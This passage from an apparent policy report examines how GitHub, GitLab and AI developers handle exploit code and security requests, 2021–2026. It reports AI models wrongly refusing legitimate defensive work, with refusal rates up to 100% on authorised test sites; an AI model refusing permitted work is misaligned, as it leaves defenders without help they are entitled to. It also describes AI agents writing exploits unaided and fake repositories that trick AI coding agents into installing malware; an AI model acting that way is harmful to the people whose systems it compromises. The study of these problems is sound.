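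AI speeds up the work of turning information about a flaw into an exploit. Google's analysts told Greig that attackers may be using language models to compare software versions and to read patches, advisories and proof-of-concept code. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November 2026, Google and Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Laurente-Ticong (2026) wrote in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that the framework's designers built it to work from the patches.

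*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from an investment firm, describes a case the security company GreyNoise investigated. At the end of August, one operator's AI agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into the first victim within four hours of starting. Garrity had called the danger from AI overhyped, but his data ended in June.

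Attackers may not even need a patch to develop an exploit. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quoted a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of an undisclosed flaw, well before the patch was public.

These cases, like Saebo and colleagues' test of AI agents, weaken the older debate's assumption that an attacker without public code must find a skilled person to write some. Withholding an exploit for 30 days after a patch now protects fewer people than it did in 2021, since an attacker with a capable model can start from the patch. The delay may still slow down attackers whose tools fail without a working example. A defender with the same model can also build a test from the patch, and so has less need for someone else's exploit.

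### The missing study of takedowns

None of these studies measures what happens to attacks after a host removes an exploit. Householder and colleagues recorded when exploits were published but not when they were removed. Cyentia compared flaws with and without public code, which doesn't show what happens when code is removed after people have copied it. Collier and colleagues measured the effect of a ban, but Hack Forums had closed a market for attacks, which customers could not save and keep using as they can with exploit code.

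Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for penetration testers that criminals often misuse, fell from more than a quarter of the malware families in Mandiant's investigations in 2021 to 2% in 2025, according to Help Net Security. These figures don't establish whether restrictions caused the drop. Criminals may have lost access to the tool, or they may have switched to others that defenders were less likely to recognise.

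A proper study of exploit removals would need the time of each removal, a count of the copies left elsewhere, and daily attack figures for the affected flaw and for similar flaws whose exploits stayed online. Jang's exploit would make a poor test case because many groups were already attacking Exchange when GitHub removed the code. A login requirement would be easier to study than a removal, because GitHub could count the automated downloads that stopped when it imposed the requirement and compare that with the number of attacks in the following days.

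## GitHub's rule in use, 2021 to 2026

Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, became public on 9 December 2021, six months after GitHub's new rule took effect. Attackers began exploiting it almost immediately, and many organisations did not know which of their programs contained the library. Researchers posted working exploits on GitHub within days, and some of the best known stayed there for years.

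GitHub's June 2021 rule is an active-attack test, which bans direct support of unlawful attacks but not exploit code itself. Under this rule, GitHub had grounds to act against a Log4Shell exploit only if the owner had posted it to support an attack, or if attackers' software was downloading it from GitHub on a very large scale. Under the standard GitHub used to remove Nguyen Jang's Exchange exploit in March 2021, it should have removed every Log4Shell exploit as well.

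GitHub left the exploits up, as its rule called for. This is weak evidence of how GitHub makes its decisions, because a host rarely announces that it has decided to do nothing. It also does little to settle the suspicion of favouritism towards Microsoft, because the Apache Software Foundation maintains the library, although the flaw did affect Microsoft's game Minecraft.

### The 2024 proposal on deepfake tools

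In April 2024, GitHub reused its reasoning about exploits when it proposed a rule on software for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The proposal would ban projects "designed for" making intimate images of people without their consent or for making disinformation, as well as projects that encourage, promote, support or "suggest in any way" such uses. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, GitHub cited its 2021 malware policy, said it wanted "a similar approach here", and invited comments until 20 May.

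The two tests are less alike than GitHub suggested. The exploit rule applies only when an attack is causing harm, whereas the deepfake proposal requires no victim. The proposal would allow a general face-swapping program but ban the same program if its page advertised fake nude pictures of classmates, even if nobody had downloaded it. An equivalent rule for exploits would ban a tool whose author promoted it for breaking into other people's computers.

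The difference makes sense because defenders need working exploits and people who study deepfakes may need the general tools, but hardly anyone needs a project whose stated purpose is to make intimate images of people without their consent. A reviewer can also apply such a rule by reading the project's description. But a developer can get around it by deleting the incriminating sentence and keeping the code.

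### Repositories that infect their visitors

Some criminals set up GitHub repositories, the sets of files that make up projects on the site, that look like useful programs or exploits but infect the computer of anyone who runs them. GitHub's rule clearly bans this, and the dual-use exemption doesn't apply because the repositories never had an honest purpose.

Exploits make good bait because people who look for them expect to run unfamiliar code and see antivirus warnings. In *How security professionals are being attacked* (2022), Soufian El Yadmani, Robin The and Olga Gadyatskaya collected 47,313 GitHub repositories that offered proof-of-concept exploits for vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2021. They searched the repositories for blacklisted internet addresses, programs that antivirus software flags, and disguised code that steals data or fetches malware. They classed 4,893 as malicious, or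 about 10%. In a revised version, they counted only 899 out of 47,285, or 1.9%.

The difference between the two figures shows how hard it is to recognise a malicious exploit automatically, since a genuine exploit can also set off an antivirus alarm or contain a suspicious address. Even the lower figure means that about one repository in fifty was malicious, which is a serious risk for a tester who tries several PoCs a week.

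Criminals were still using the method three years later. *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes repositories advertised as containing exploits. Their code instead installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, recorded the screen and watched through the webcam. GitHub removed the repositories. ThaiCERT advised people to run untrusted code only on an isolated machine.

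In July 2026, *Hundreds of GitHub repos found posing as real software to push malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a campaign to spread password-stealing programs and attributed it to Russian hackers. Two weeks later, Antipov (2026) complained in *Куда смотрит GitHub?* ("Where is GitHub looking?") that malicious repositories were rapidly taking over the platform. A September campaign called RepoGhost used 52 repositories that posed as AI, cryptocurrency and exploit tools (Antipov, 2026, *Вредоносный код спрятали среди ИИ, крипты и эксплойтов*). These reports count only what investigators happened to find, so unlike the 2022 study, they can't show what share of exploit repositories is malicious, or whether that share has grown.

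GitHub's recommended notice also does little to prove that an exploit is real, since a criminal can copy the notice from a real project into a fake one. A reviewer has to read the code or run it safely. Fakes are then fairly easy to identify, because the program does something to the visitor that its page doesn't mention.

By October 2026, criminals were also aiming these traps at AI coding agents, which write and run code on a programmer's behalf. *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a repository that tricked such agents into giving attackers remote access to the programmer's Windows computer. When an agent installs what it finds on a project page, the page differs much less from an npm package, and GitHub polices npm packages more strictly.

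### The Miasma worm

In June 2026, a worm called Miasma posed a similar danger to programmers who used AI tools. It had spread to some of Microsoft's repositories, and Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories while it investigated. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reported that the attackers wanted the passwords and access keys of people who opened the code in AI coding tools. Neowin's *Microsoft had to shut down 70+ GitHub repos after getting hacked* reported that, in some of these tools, just opening an infected repository could start the malware.

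Microsoft said it had removed the repositories temporarily to check for malicious content, and it restored some of them after review. This resembles the temporary restrictions in GitHub's guidance, but it doesn't show how GitHub treats outsiders, because Microsoft owned both the repositories and GitHub.

The worm's complete source code then appeared on GitHub. Clubic's *Le code source d'une des pires cyberattaques de 2026* (2026) warned that anyone who could copy a repository could now repeat the attack, without any expertise. This is a much harder case than a fake exploit. Reading the source does not infect anyone, and the bank's engineer could use it to write a detection rule. Under the active-attack test, a researcher may publish the code for study, but the worm's operators may not publish it to recruit other attackers. The two copies could be identical, so GitHub would have to find out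 who had posted the code and why.

### Nightmare-Eclipse and the two suspensions

GitHub's most disputed decision under the 2021 rule concerned a researcher who called himself Nightmare-Eclipse, or Chaotic Eclipse. On 2 April 2026, he published an exploit called BlueHammer for an unpatched flaw in Defender, the antivirus program in Windows. By late May, he had released five more Windows exploits: RedSun, UnDefend, YellowKey, GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma. Most of the flaws gave full control of a computer to someone who already had limited access to it, so they were less dangerous on their own than the Exchange flaws of 2021, which exposed servers to attack directly from the internet.

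Accounts differ on whether he had told Microsoft first. Microsoft stated in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that nobody had shared the details with it before publication. But according to *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026), the researcher said he had reported the flaws and supplied exploit code, and he alleged that Microsoft had deleted the account he used for reporting bugs. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* gives a version between the two, in which a disagreement over an earlier report led him to publish flaws he had not reported.

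The harm is better documented. According to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026), the security company Huntress confirmed that attackers were using the three Defender exploits as early as 10 April. The attackers entered networks with stolen passwords, then used the exploits to gain more control. According to the same article, Microsoft patched BlueHammer in April, but RedSun and UnDefend still had no fix in May. The patches for the other three came in June.

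GitHub took down his account around 23 May. He uploaded the six exploits to GitLab, a competing host, which blocked his account there too. Cyber Security News dates the GitLab block to 26 May, while Notebookcheck (2026) gives 26 to 27 May.

GitHub does not seem to have given a public reason. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reported that the reasons were "as-of-yet unspecified". In a statement a few days later, Microsoft called publishing exploits for unpatched flaws "never justifiable" but did not mention the GitHub account. It is also unclear whether Microsoft or GitHub made the decision, because SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft disabled the account, while most other outlets named GitHub. Notebookcheck gave GitLab's reason as the hosting of "weaponized" zero-day exploit code.

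GitLab has a written exception for malware research, with conditions that are easier to check than GitHub's. The project's description must state its purpose and author, and the project must include details that GitLab's security staff can verify independently, such as a link to an article about the research. Any malicious files must be in password-protected archives, with the password in the project's notes. An anonymous researcher who hurriedly copied six exploits to GitLab may well have failed these conditions, but GitLab is not known to have said so. Suspended users can ask GitLab's support team for reinstatement.

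In an angry post quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the researcher accused Microsoft of flagging his GitHub account and wiping it from public view "just like that", and promised a release on 14 July that would leave the company's "bones" shattered. GitHub bans threats of violence and harassment of its employees, which might have been another ground for a suspension. But this threat cannot explain the ban, because he made it afterwards.

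Other security people criticised Microsoft, mainly for mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit and law enforcement in the same statement as the disclosures. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft analyst quoted by Windows Central, called Microsoft "the biggest distributor of zero days, via Github". He added that a researcher can hardly report flaws responsibly after losing the account used to report them. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems conceded that the researcher might have been unreasonable, but thought that deleting repositories and talking about criminal investigations had done damage well beyond this dispute.

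Simpson cites a US government survey in which 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. On 1 June, Microsoft said it had no intention of pursuing people for doing or publishing security research. It also conceded that "some interactions have fallen short", according to The Record's *Researcher publishes GitHub token-stealing exploit, blames Microsoft’s disclosure process*. That week, another researcher, Ammar Askar, published an exploit that could steal a user's key to GitHub, after giving the company about an hour's notice. He blamed Microsoft's handling of an earlier report of his, so his complaint was separate from the suspension. He posted the exploit on his own blog, where GitHub could not remove it.

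### After the bans

After the suspensions, Nightmare-Eclipse released another Windows exploit, LegacyHive, on 14 July, the day of Microsoft's monthly patches. SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops ‘LegacyHive’ Windows Zero-Day* (2026) reported that he had deliberately weakened it to prevent immediate attacks, and that someone could restore the full version with some work. This was milder than his threat, and closer to how many researchers publish proof-of-concept code. SecurityWeek did not name the host, but Expert Insights' *Nightmare Eclipse Releases LegacyHive Windows Zero-Day With Stripped PoC After Patch Tuesday* (2026) placed the release on GitHub, which is hard to reconcile with the ban unless he had opened another account.

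In early September, he broadened his targets and published exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast, according to *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026). A few days later, he revealed that he was Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked for Microsoft's Security Response Center. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another release on 22 September. By then, he had published at least eight exploits since losing his GitHub account.

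*Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) gives Naceri's account of the dispute. Microsoft told him in September 2024 that it was dismissing him because he had put customers at risk by sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders. He says nobody told him which vulnerability or which outsiders. He took the company to a labour court in Cologne, which upheld the dismissal, and he says the case cost him more than $200,000. He describes the exploits as a protest against the dismissal and says they were "never about the bounties", though in May he had complained of receiving nothing for his reports. Microsoft had not publicly answered his account by mid-September.

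GitHub presumes good intentions, which is harder to do when someone publishes exploits to punish a former employer. But in May GitHub had not said publicly that it knew who he was, and anger at a vendor was common among the people who posted to Bugtraq. An exploit published in anger is also just as useful to a tester as one published to teach.

### Exploitarium

A month after the suspensions, GitHub hosted a similar collection of exploits for other people's software. On 27 June 2026, someone using the name "bikini" published about 15 exploits in a repository called Exploitarium, which grew to more than 30 within days. They targeted open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the video player VLC and the file archiver 7-Zip. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* reported that bikini had not told any of the maintainers.

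Bikini had followed coordinated disclosure before but now thought open disclosure was better "in 99% of circumstances". Bikini repeated the old argument that publication speeds up patching, and also argued that current flaws are more likely to draw beginners into the profession, because beginners find it dull to install outdated software to test a flaw that is already fixed.

Bikini found the flaws by using an OpenAI model to automate fuzzing, which feeds a program random or invalid data until it fails. The author first named the model as GPT-5.5-3-Codex-Spark, then changed the description to GPT-5.3. Bikini stressed that this work doesn't require the best available model, and told the magazine that the model's safeguards had caused no problems. Bikini also said that the findings were checked, and the exploits typed, by hand. If so, the model was used to find faults in public code, as maintainers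 also use models to do, and wasn't asked for an exploit that OpenAI's safeguards might have blocked.

The most severe flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10, was in libssh2, a library that programs use to connect securely to other computers. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, told the magazine that attackers were exploiting it. The maintainers had written a fix but had not yet released it. Another researcher had separately reported the same flaw, so some of the danger might have existed even without Exploitarium. Andrews also said that the security community had dismissed some of the other entries as unimportant.

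Defenders also used the repository. Andrews wrote 44 detection rules from the exploits and published them, partly on GitHub. A login requirement would not have stopped him, but removing the repository early might have.

Exploitarium carried a warning against malicious use. When asked whether it would deter anyone, bikini answered, "Of course not." GitHub nevertheless recommends this kind of notice. The repository was still online and growing when Infosecurity Magazine covered it. That outcome fits the active-attack test because bikini had published the exploits to teach, and attackers' use of a flaw does not show that they used GitHub to deliver the attack.

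### Bans without a public explanation

In October 2026, the malware archive vx-underground reported that GitHub had banned it. GitHub's 2021 rule allows collections of malware samples, so a ban for storing them would conflict with the rule, but a ban for something else, such as spreading live malware to visitors, might not.

Legitimate researchers can also lose an account without knowing why. Roelof Temmingh created Maltego, a well-known tool for investigating people and organisations through public information. Indicator reported that he was adding links to a list of research tools on GitHub when the page and his whole account disappeared from public view. His list did not consist of exploits, but his experience resembles the disappearance Naceri described.

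### Whether GitHub followed its written steps

The main cases differ in ways that make it hard to blame any single factor. The table includes Jang's exploit for comparison.

| | ProxyLogon, GitHub, 2021 | Nightmare-Eclipse, GitHub, 2026 | Nightmare-Eclipse, GitLab, 2026 | Exploitarium, GitHub, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch available | Yes | For some of the six flaws | For some of the six flaws | Not at first publication |
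| Attackers using the flaws | Yes | Yes, at least three | Yes, at least three | Yes, at least one |
| Host's owner was the vendor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Action | Removed the exploit | Took down the account | Suspended the account | None reported |
| Reason given | Attackers were exploiting a recently disclosed flaw | None reported | "Weaponized" exploit code, according to Notebookcheck | None needed |
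| Copies elsewhere | On archive sites | On GitLab for a few days, and in wider circulation | In wider circulation | Original still online when reported |

Anyone who accused GitHub of favouritism in 2021 will find the table suspicious, because both GitHub removals concerned Microsoft products and the collection that stayed online concerned products made by others. But GitLab, which Microsoft does not own, also suspended Nightmare-Eclipse. Beaumont calls GitLab a Microsoft partner, though that is a much weaker connection than ownership. Nightmare-Eclipse had also released his exploits over several weeks, during which attackers used three of them, whereas Exploitarium was only days old. Three cases on GitHub are too few to tell whether favouritism, attackers' use of the exploits or the time they had been online explains the different outcomes.

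GitHub's condition for restricting dual-use content is that attackers' software is fetching it from the site on a large scale. Huntress saw attackers using the Defender exploits, but the reports do not describe their software doing this. Even if it was, GitHub's usual step would have been to require a login for those files. Instead, GitHub took down the whole account, including exploits that nobody was known to have used in an attack.

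Naceri's complaint suggests that the ban surprised him, but it does not prove that GitHub failed to contact him as promised in its guidance. The ban does not look temporary. News reports mention no appeal or reinstatement, and Burnel still described the account as deleted in September.

The other possibility is that GitHub treated the exploits as a violation rather than as dual-use content needing a temporary restriction. GitHub has full discretion to suspend an account after a violation, so it would not have needed to try a login requirement first. But it would have had to decide that the exploits directly supported an unlawful attack and had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began. That is hard to argue for BlueHammer, which Naceri published eight days before Huntress's first reported sighting of attacks. His later exploits fit slightly better because he knew by then that attackers would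 use them, but the rule does not make an author responsible for attacks he could merely foresee.

The suspension may have had a different and good basis, such as harassment. GitHub could settle the question by naming the rule it applied. In a post about its transparency reports, GitHub describes its general approach as restricting content "in the narrowest way possible", with a chance to appeal and "transparency around our actions". This suspension was broad, and GitHub has stated no reason that outsiders could assess. By contrast, its removals of fake exploits clearly fit the rule, because those repositories were used to attack their visitors.

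In late July 2026, two months after GitHub suspended the account, its guidance still allowed exploits for research and did not require telling the vendor first or waiting for a patch. Under that guidance, Naceri's exploits for unpatched flaws would have been as acceptable in July as Exploitarium's, unless GitHub had unpublished evidence about their purpose.

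## Early model rules on hacking requests, and tests of refusals, 2022 to 2026

While GitHub was applying its 2021 rule, language model companies were writing their own rules on hacking, and the early ones were short. Since 2024, researchers have tested how models respond to security requests. Depending on the test, models refused from almost none to all of the legitimate requests. None of the tests measured whether refusals stop attacks.

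### OpenAI's rules for users and for models

Until October 2022, programmers who built a product on OpenAI's models had to submit it and wait for approval, much as exploit authors waited for an editor at Exploit-DB. OpenAI dropped the wait that month, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies*. In November it also stopped requiring registration and relied on automated and manual checks for violations instead.

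By 2023, OpenAI had banned the generation of malware, which it described as code designed to disrupt or damage a computer system or gain unauthorised access to it. Because this rule depended on what the code was designed to do, it was unclear whether it applied to the hospital's tester. An exploit is designed to get into a system, but the hospital has authorised its use. The January 2024 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* banned unauthorised activities that violate the security of a service or system, which made the owner's permission decisive. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) kept the emphasis on permission by banning the breach of another person's system.

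These policies bind users, while OpenAI describes how its models should answer in a separate document, the Model Spec, first published in draft with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should not give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should offer neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. This rule depends on the amount of detail and the likely effect, and does not mention permission. Read literally, it would let a model explain the mail-server flaw to the hospital's tester but not write the program that checks for it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

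Under another rule, a model should refuse anyone who reveals an illicit intention, even if it would give the same information to someone else. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who simply asks, but not for one who says they want to buy enough explosives to fill it. If the intention is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions, as GitHub does, and it should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse.

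It is reasonable to treat an announced crime differently from a claim of permission. The announcement is good evidence of a crime, while the claim proves little because honest testers and criminals both make it. However, the rule applies only to people who announce their plans.

OpenAI also lets a model translate, classify or summarise dangerous material a user pastes in, because the user already has it. The model should not add anything dangerous or supply missing parts, even for research. For instance, the bank's engineer could ask a model to classify Jang's Exchange exploit, but the model should not repair the faults Jang put in it.

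### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already allowed the company to warn users who broke its rules or adjust their safety settings. The company added a section on attacks against computers and networks in September 2025. Its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) explained that agents had created new risks, including malware and large-scale abuse, and that Anthropic still supported defensive work.

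By June 2026, the section banned bypassing security controls "without authorization" and building automated tools to compromise many systems without authorisation. The bans on malware and denial-of-service tools did not contain those words. However, Anthropic's conditional exemption for authorised testing applied to the whole section, and it also covered work within an authorised bug bounty programme or disclosure policy. The exemption therefore seems to cover a tester who needs imitation ransomware for a client's exercise, although the malware ban, read alone, suggests otherwise.

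Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids content that facilitates spam, phishing or malware, or that disrupts other people's services. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, the same four that YouTube recognises. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid making malicious code or doing anything that could impair a website or computer system.

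According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of developers' policies, developers can usually limit the queries of users who break the rules or ban their accounts. They can't do either to someone who has downloaded a Llama model and runs it on their own computer.

| Rule | What it restricts | What the decision turns on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, users, 2023 | Generating malware | Material and its design |
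| OpenAI, users, 2024 | Unauthorised violations of security | Permission |
| OpenAI, models, 2025 | Actionable steps for illicit or harmful acts | Detail and effect, plus any stated illicit purpose |
| Anthropic, users, 2026 | Listed attacks, malware and attack tools | Material and permission |
| Google, users | Content that facilitates malware or disruption | Material and effect, with exceptions for purpose |
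| Meta, users | Malicious code and impairing systems | Material and effect |

None of these rules gives a model a way to find out whether the user has permission, so the model might refuse a request that the usage policy allows.

### What counts as a refusal

Researchers usually measure wrongful refusals by the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses. To calculate it, they have to decide which requests are legitimate and which answers count as refusals.

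Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, separate four outcomes: the model declines, it helps but withholds the operational part, it complies in full, or the provider's filter blocks the request and the user gets no answer from the model. On 50 ambiguous requests, GPT-5.6 Sol never refused, but it gave only limited help with ten, and OpenAI's filter blocked another ten. Counting only the model's own refusals would give zero, although the user did not get full help on 20 of the 50 requests.

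Many researchers look for stock phrases instead. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a test of security agents, counts a message as a refusal if it contains an apology, a statement of inability or a mention of policy, and the agent takes no action. It also counts a flag from the provider's filter as a refusal. One part of the study counts refusals only when the agent also failed the task, while the other counts any refusal, even if a later attempt succeeded, so the same behaviour can produce two different rates. The study describes the phrase search as a heuristic.

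### CyberSecEval 2 and the student defenders

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of tests from Meta, introduced the false refusal rate for security requests, which is the share of harmless but malicious-looking requests that a model refuses. The researchers compared this with how often models refused to help with attacks, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the attack requests alone. Several models refused less than 15% of the harmless requests, but Meta's CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

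These figures are only of historical interest, since all the models are long outdated. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of test requests, also notes that CyberSecEval 2 reported no measure of agreement between raters. The omission matters most for borderline requests, on which experts often disagree.

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study from the company Scale AI, used requests from student teams that were defending live systems against professional attackers at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The study covered three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

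The models often refused requests for ordinary defensive work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

Models refused the students more often when they mentioned their authorisation. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission, and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing a word such as "exploit", they refused 50.0% of those that also mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with people trying to trick them.

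That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the attack-related words, and that about ten of those also mentioned authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate would represent about five refusals. They also imply that the 11.2% refusal rate for requests without attack words comes from nearly all the other requests in the collection, although the paper calls those requests semantically equivalent. Students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things.

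To deal with this, the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from refused requests and tried them again. The refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But their description suggests that they retried only the refused requests. If so, the rate could not have risen, and some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt even with the same wording. A fair test would have retried the original wording as well.

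The study also offers some evidence that the models were responding to a request's overall resemblance to an attack, and not just to forbidden words. That resemblance is harder for a defender to avoid than a word. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical representation of the whole request, and another from only the attack words and mentions of authorisation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572.

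A program identified refusals by searching for phrases, so it would count a full answer as a refusal if it warned that the code "could be used for" harm. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found refusals in 35%, whereas the program had flagged 50%, so the paper treats its rates as upper bounds. But the reported agreement of 80% implies that the program made errors in both directions: about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals, and about five of the 100 unflagged ones were. Unflagged responses outnumber flagged ones by seven to one in the full collection. If the same error rates apply there, the two kinds of mistake roughly cancel out, and the overall rate of 12.2% may be about right rather than too high.

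### What newer models refuse

Saebo and colleagues tested ten recent models on 430 vulnerable programs. For each program, a model had to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (PoC) and write an exploit, starting afresh each time. The researchers counted explanations and the two weaker levels of PoC as safe, and the stronger PoCs and all exploits as risky.

Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, refused every risky request and 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models answered some risky requests but were poor at telling weak proof-of-concept exploits from strong ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely refused. They completed 62% to 68% of the safe tasks whose results the researchers could check, and 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

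The high rates for closed models are the best evidence that wrongful refusal continued after the models of 2024, but they depend on which requests the researchers think a model should refuse. Saebo and colleagues think every model should refuse to write an exploit, so they count a model as correct when it refuses the hospital's authorised tester. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the tester's request would be legitimate.

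Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested agents that carry out website attacks themselves. They built 20 simple practice sites with known flaws, gave the sites the addresses of real institutions inside a closed test environment, and asked eight models to attack each site five times. Because no real site was at risk, they counted every refusal as wrongful.

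| Model | Practice sites refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% |

Utility here is the share of attacks a model can carry out multiplied by the share of requests it accepts. Nemotron scores badly because it could carry out few of the attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well mainly because it rarely refuses, and Jones and colleagues point out that this also makes it more useful to criminals.

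In a second test, the agents saw real websites through a relay that added realistic vulnerable pages. The sites belonged to government, healthcare, power and transport organisations, and Jones and colleagues think an agent should always refuse to attack such targets. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, GPT-5.1 Codex 21%, and the other six models 5% or less. An agent examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts. All eight models ran inside OpenAI's Codex software, so the Claude and Gemini results may not match what customers see in Anthropic's and Google's own products.

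Jones and colleagues conclude that an agent should check what a target is instead of relying on the user's description. They propose that agents always attack obvious practice systems when asked, never attack the four kinds of critical organisation, and decide all other cases by context. This would reduce both kinds of error in their tests. But an agent following the proposal would always refuse the hospital's tester, because healthcare is one of the four kinds. Checking the target can also show that a server belongs to a hospital but not whether the hospital has agreed to a test.

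The results look much better for ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues put 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site, to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three experts had sorted the questions into equal groups of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk. In a sample of 25 questions from each group, or 200 requests per group across the eight models, the models fully answered 199 harmless requests, 144 ambiguous ones and 102 high-risk ones.

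In one high-risk question, a person wanted to check how their own website handled password guessing from many addresses. The experts thought a model should refuse, but Anthropic's policy allows people to test systems they own, so a refusal would be wrong by that standard.

All three experts accepted the purposes of the harmless questions, whereas some of Saebo and colleagues' safe tasks required a program that triggers a flaw. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Models now seem to answer plain defensive questions reliably and to refuse much more often when the user wants working code or an attack on a test system.

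Earlier messages also affected the answers in Yang and colleagues' test. When they inserted a made-up refusal earlier in the conversation, full answers to ambiguous requests fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. In longer conversations that worked through a task in stages, full answers to harmless requests fell from 199 to 180 out of 200. A tester who works step by step may therefore meet refusals that a single-question test would miss. However, two of the eight models became more helpful overall in the longer conversations.

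GPT-5.6 Sol classified all the answers, including its own, which could have biased the results. Human experts reviewed 200 of its classifications and confirmed them all.

### A framework based on content

Linder and colleagues proposed a way to decide which requests a model should answer. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' security. They asked security experts to write harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, rate them and look for pairs that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. Whenever the experts found such a pair, the researchers added or redefined a rating, and they ended up with five ratings.

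| Dimension | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would perform | Four levels, from none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | The harm if the attack succeeded, including its spread and how easily people could detect or reverse it | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer requires | Four levels, from non-expert to about ten years' experience |
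| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve protection | Four levels, from negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Five levels, from almost never to routinely |

The first three ratings estimate a request's value to an attacker. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success, because help with most of a difficult attack adds more than help with a small or easy part. Offensive risk measures the harm a successful attack would cause. If an answer could serve several attacks, the developer can average the estimates or use the worst one.

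For defenders, benefit measures the value of one answer, and frequency indicates how many people would receive it. Complexity also counts, because an expert answer lets less experienced defenders do things they could not do alone. Linder and colleagues judge the danger of each request separately but add up the benefit across all users. They reason that a small number of capable attackers cause most of the harm, while defensive value comes from many people's everyday work.

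They leave each developer to draw up a decision tree suited to its own tolerance for risk, rather than combining the ratings into a single score. They give three examples, and the ratings below show how the outcomes differ.

| Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Permissive policy | Stricter policy | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or almost none | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Answer |
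| Meaningful | Medium | Apprentice | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Meaningful | Medium | Apprentice | Significant | Quite uncommon | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Meaningful | High | Expert | Negligible | Quite uncommon | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The second and third rows differ only in how often defenders make the request, and that difference changes the stricter policy's decision. Linder and colleagues say the strictest policy would certainly block many useful defensive requests. They do not recommend any of the three policies.

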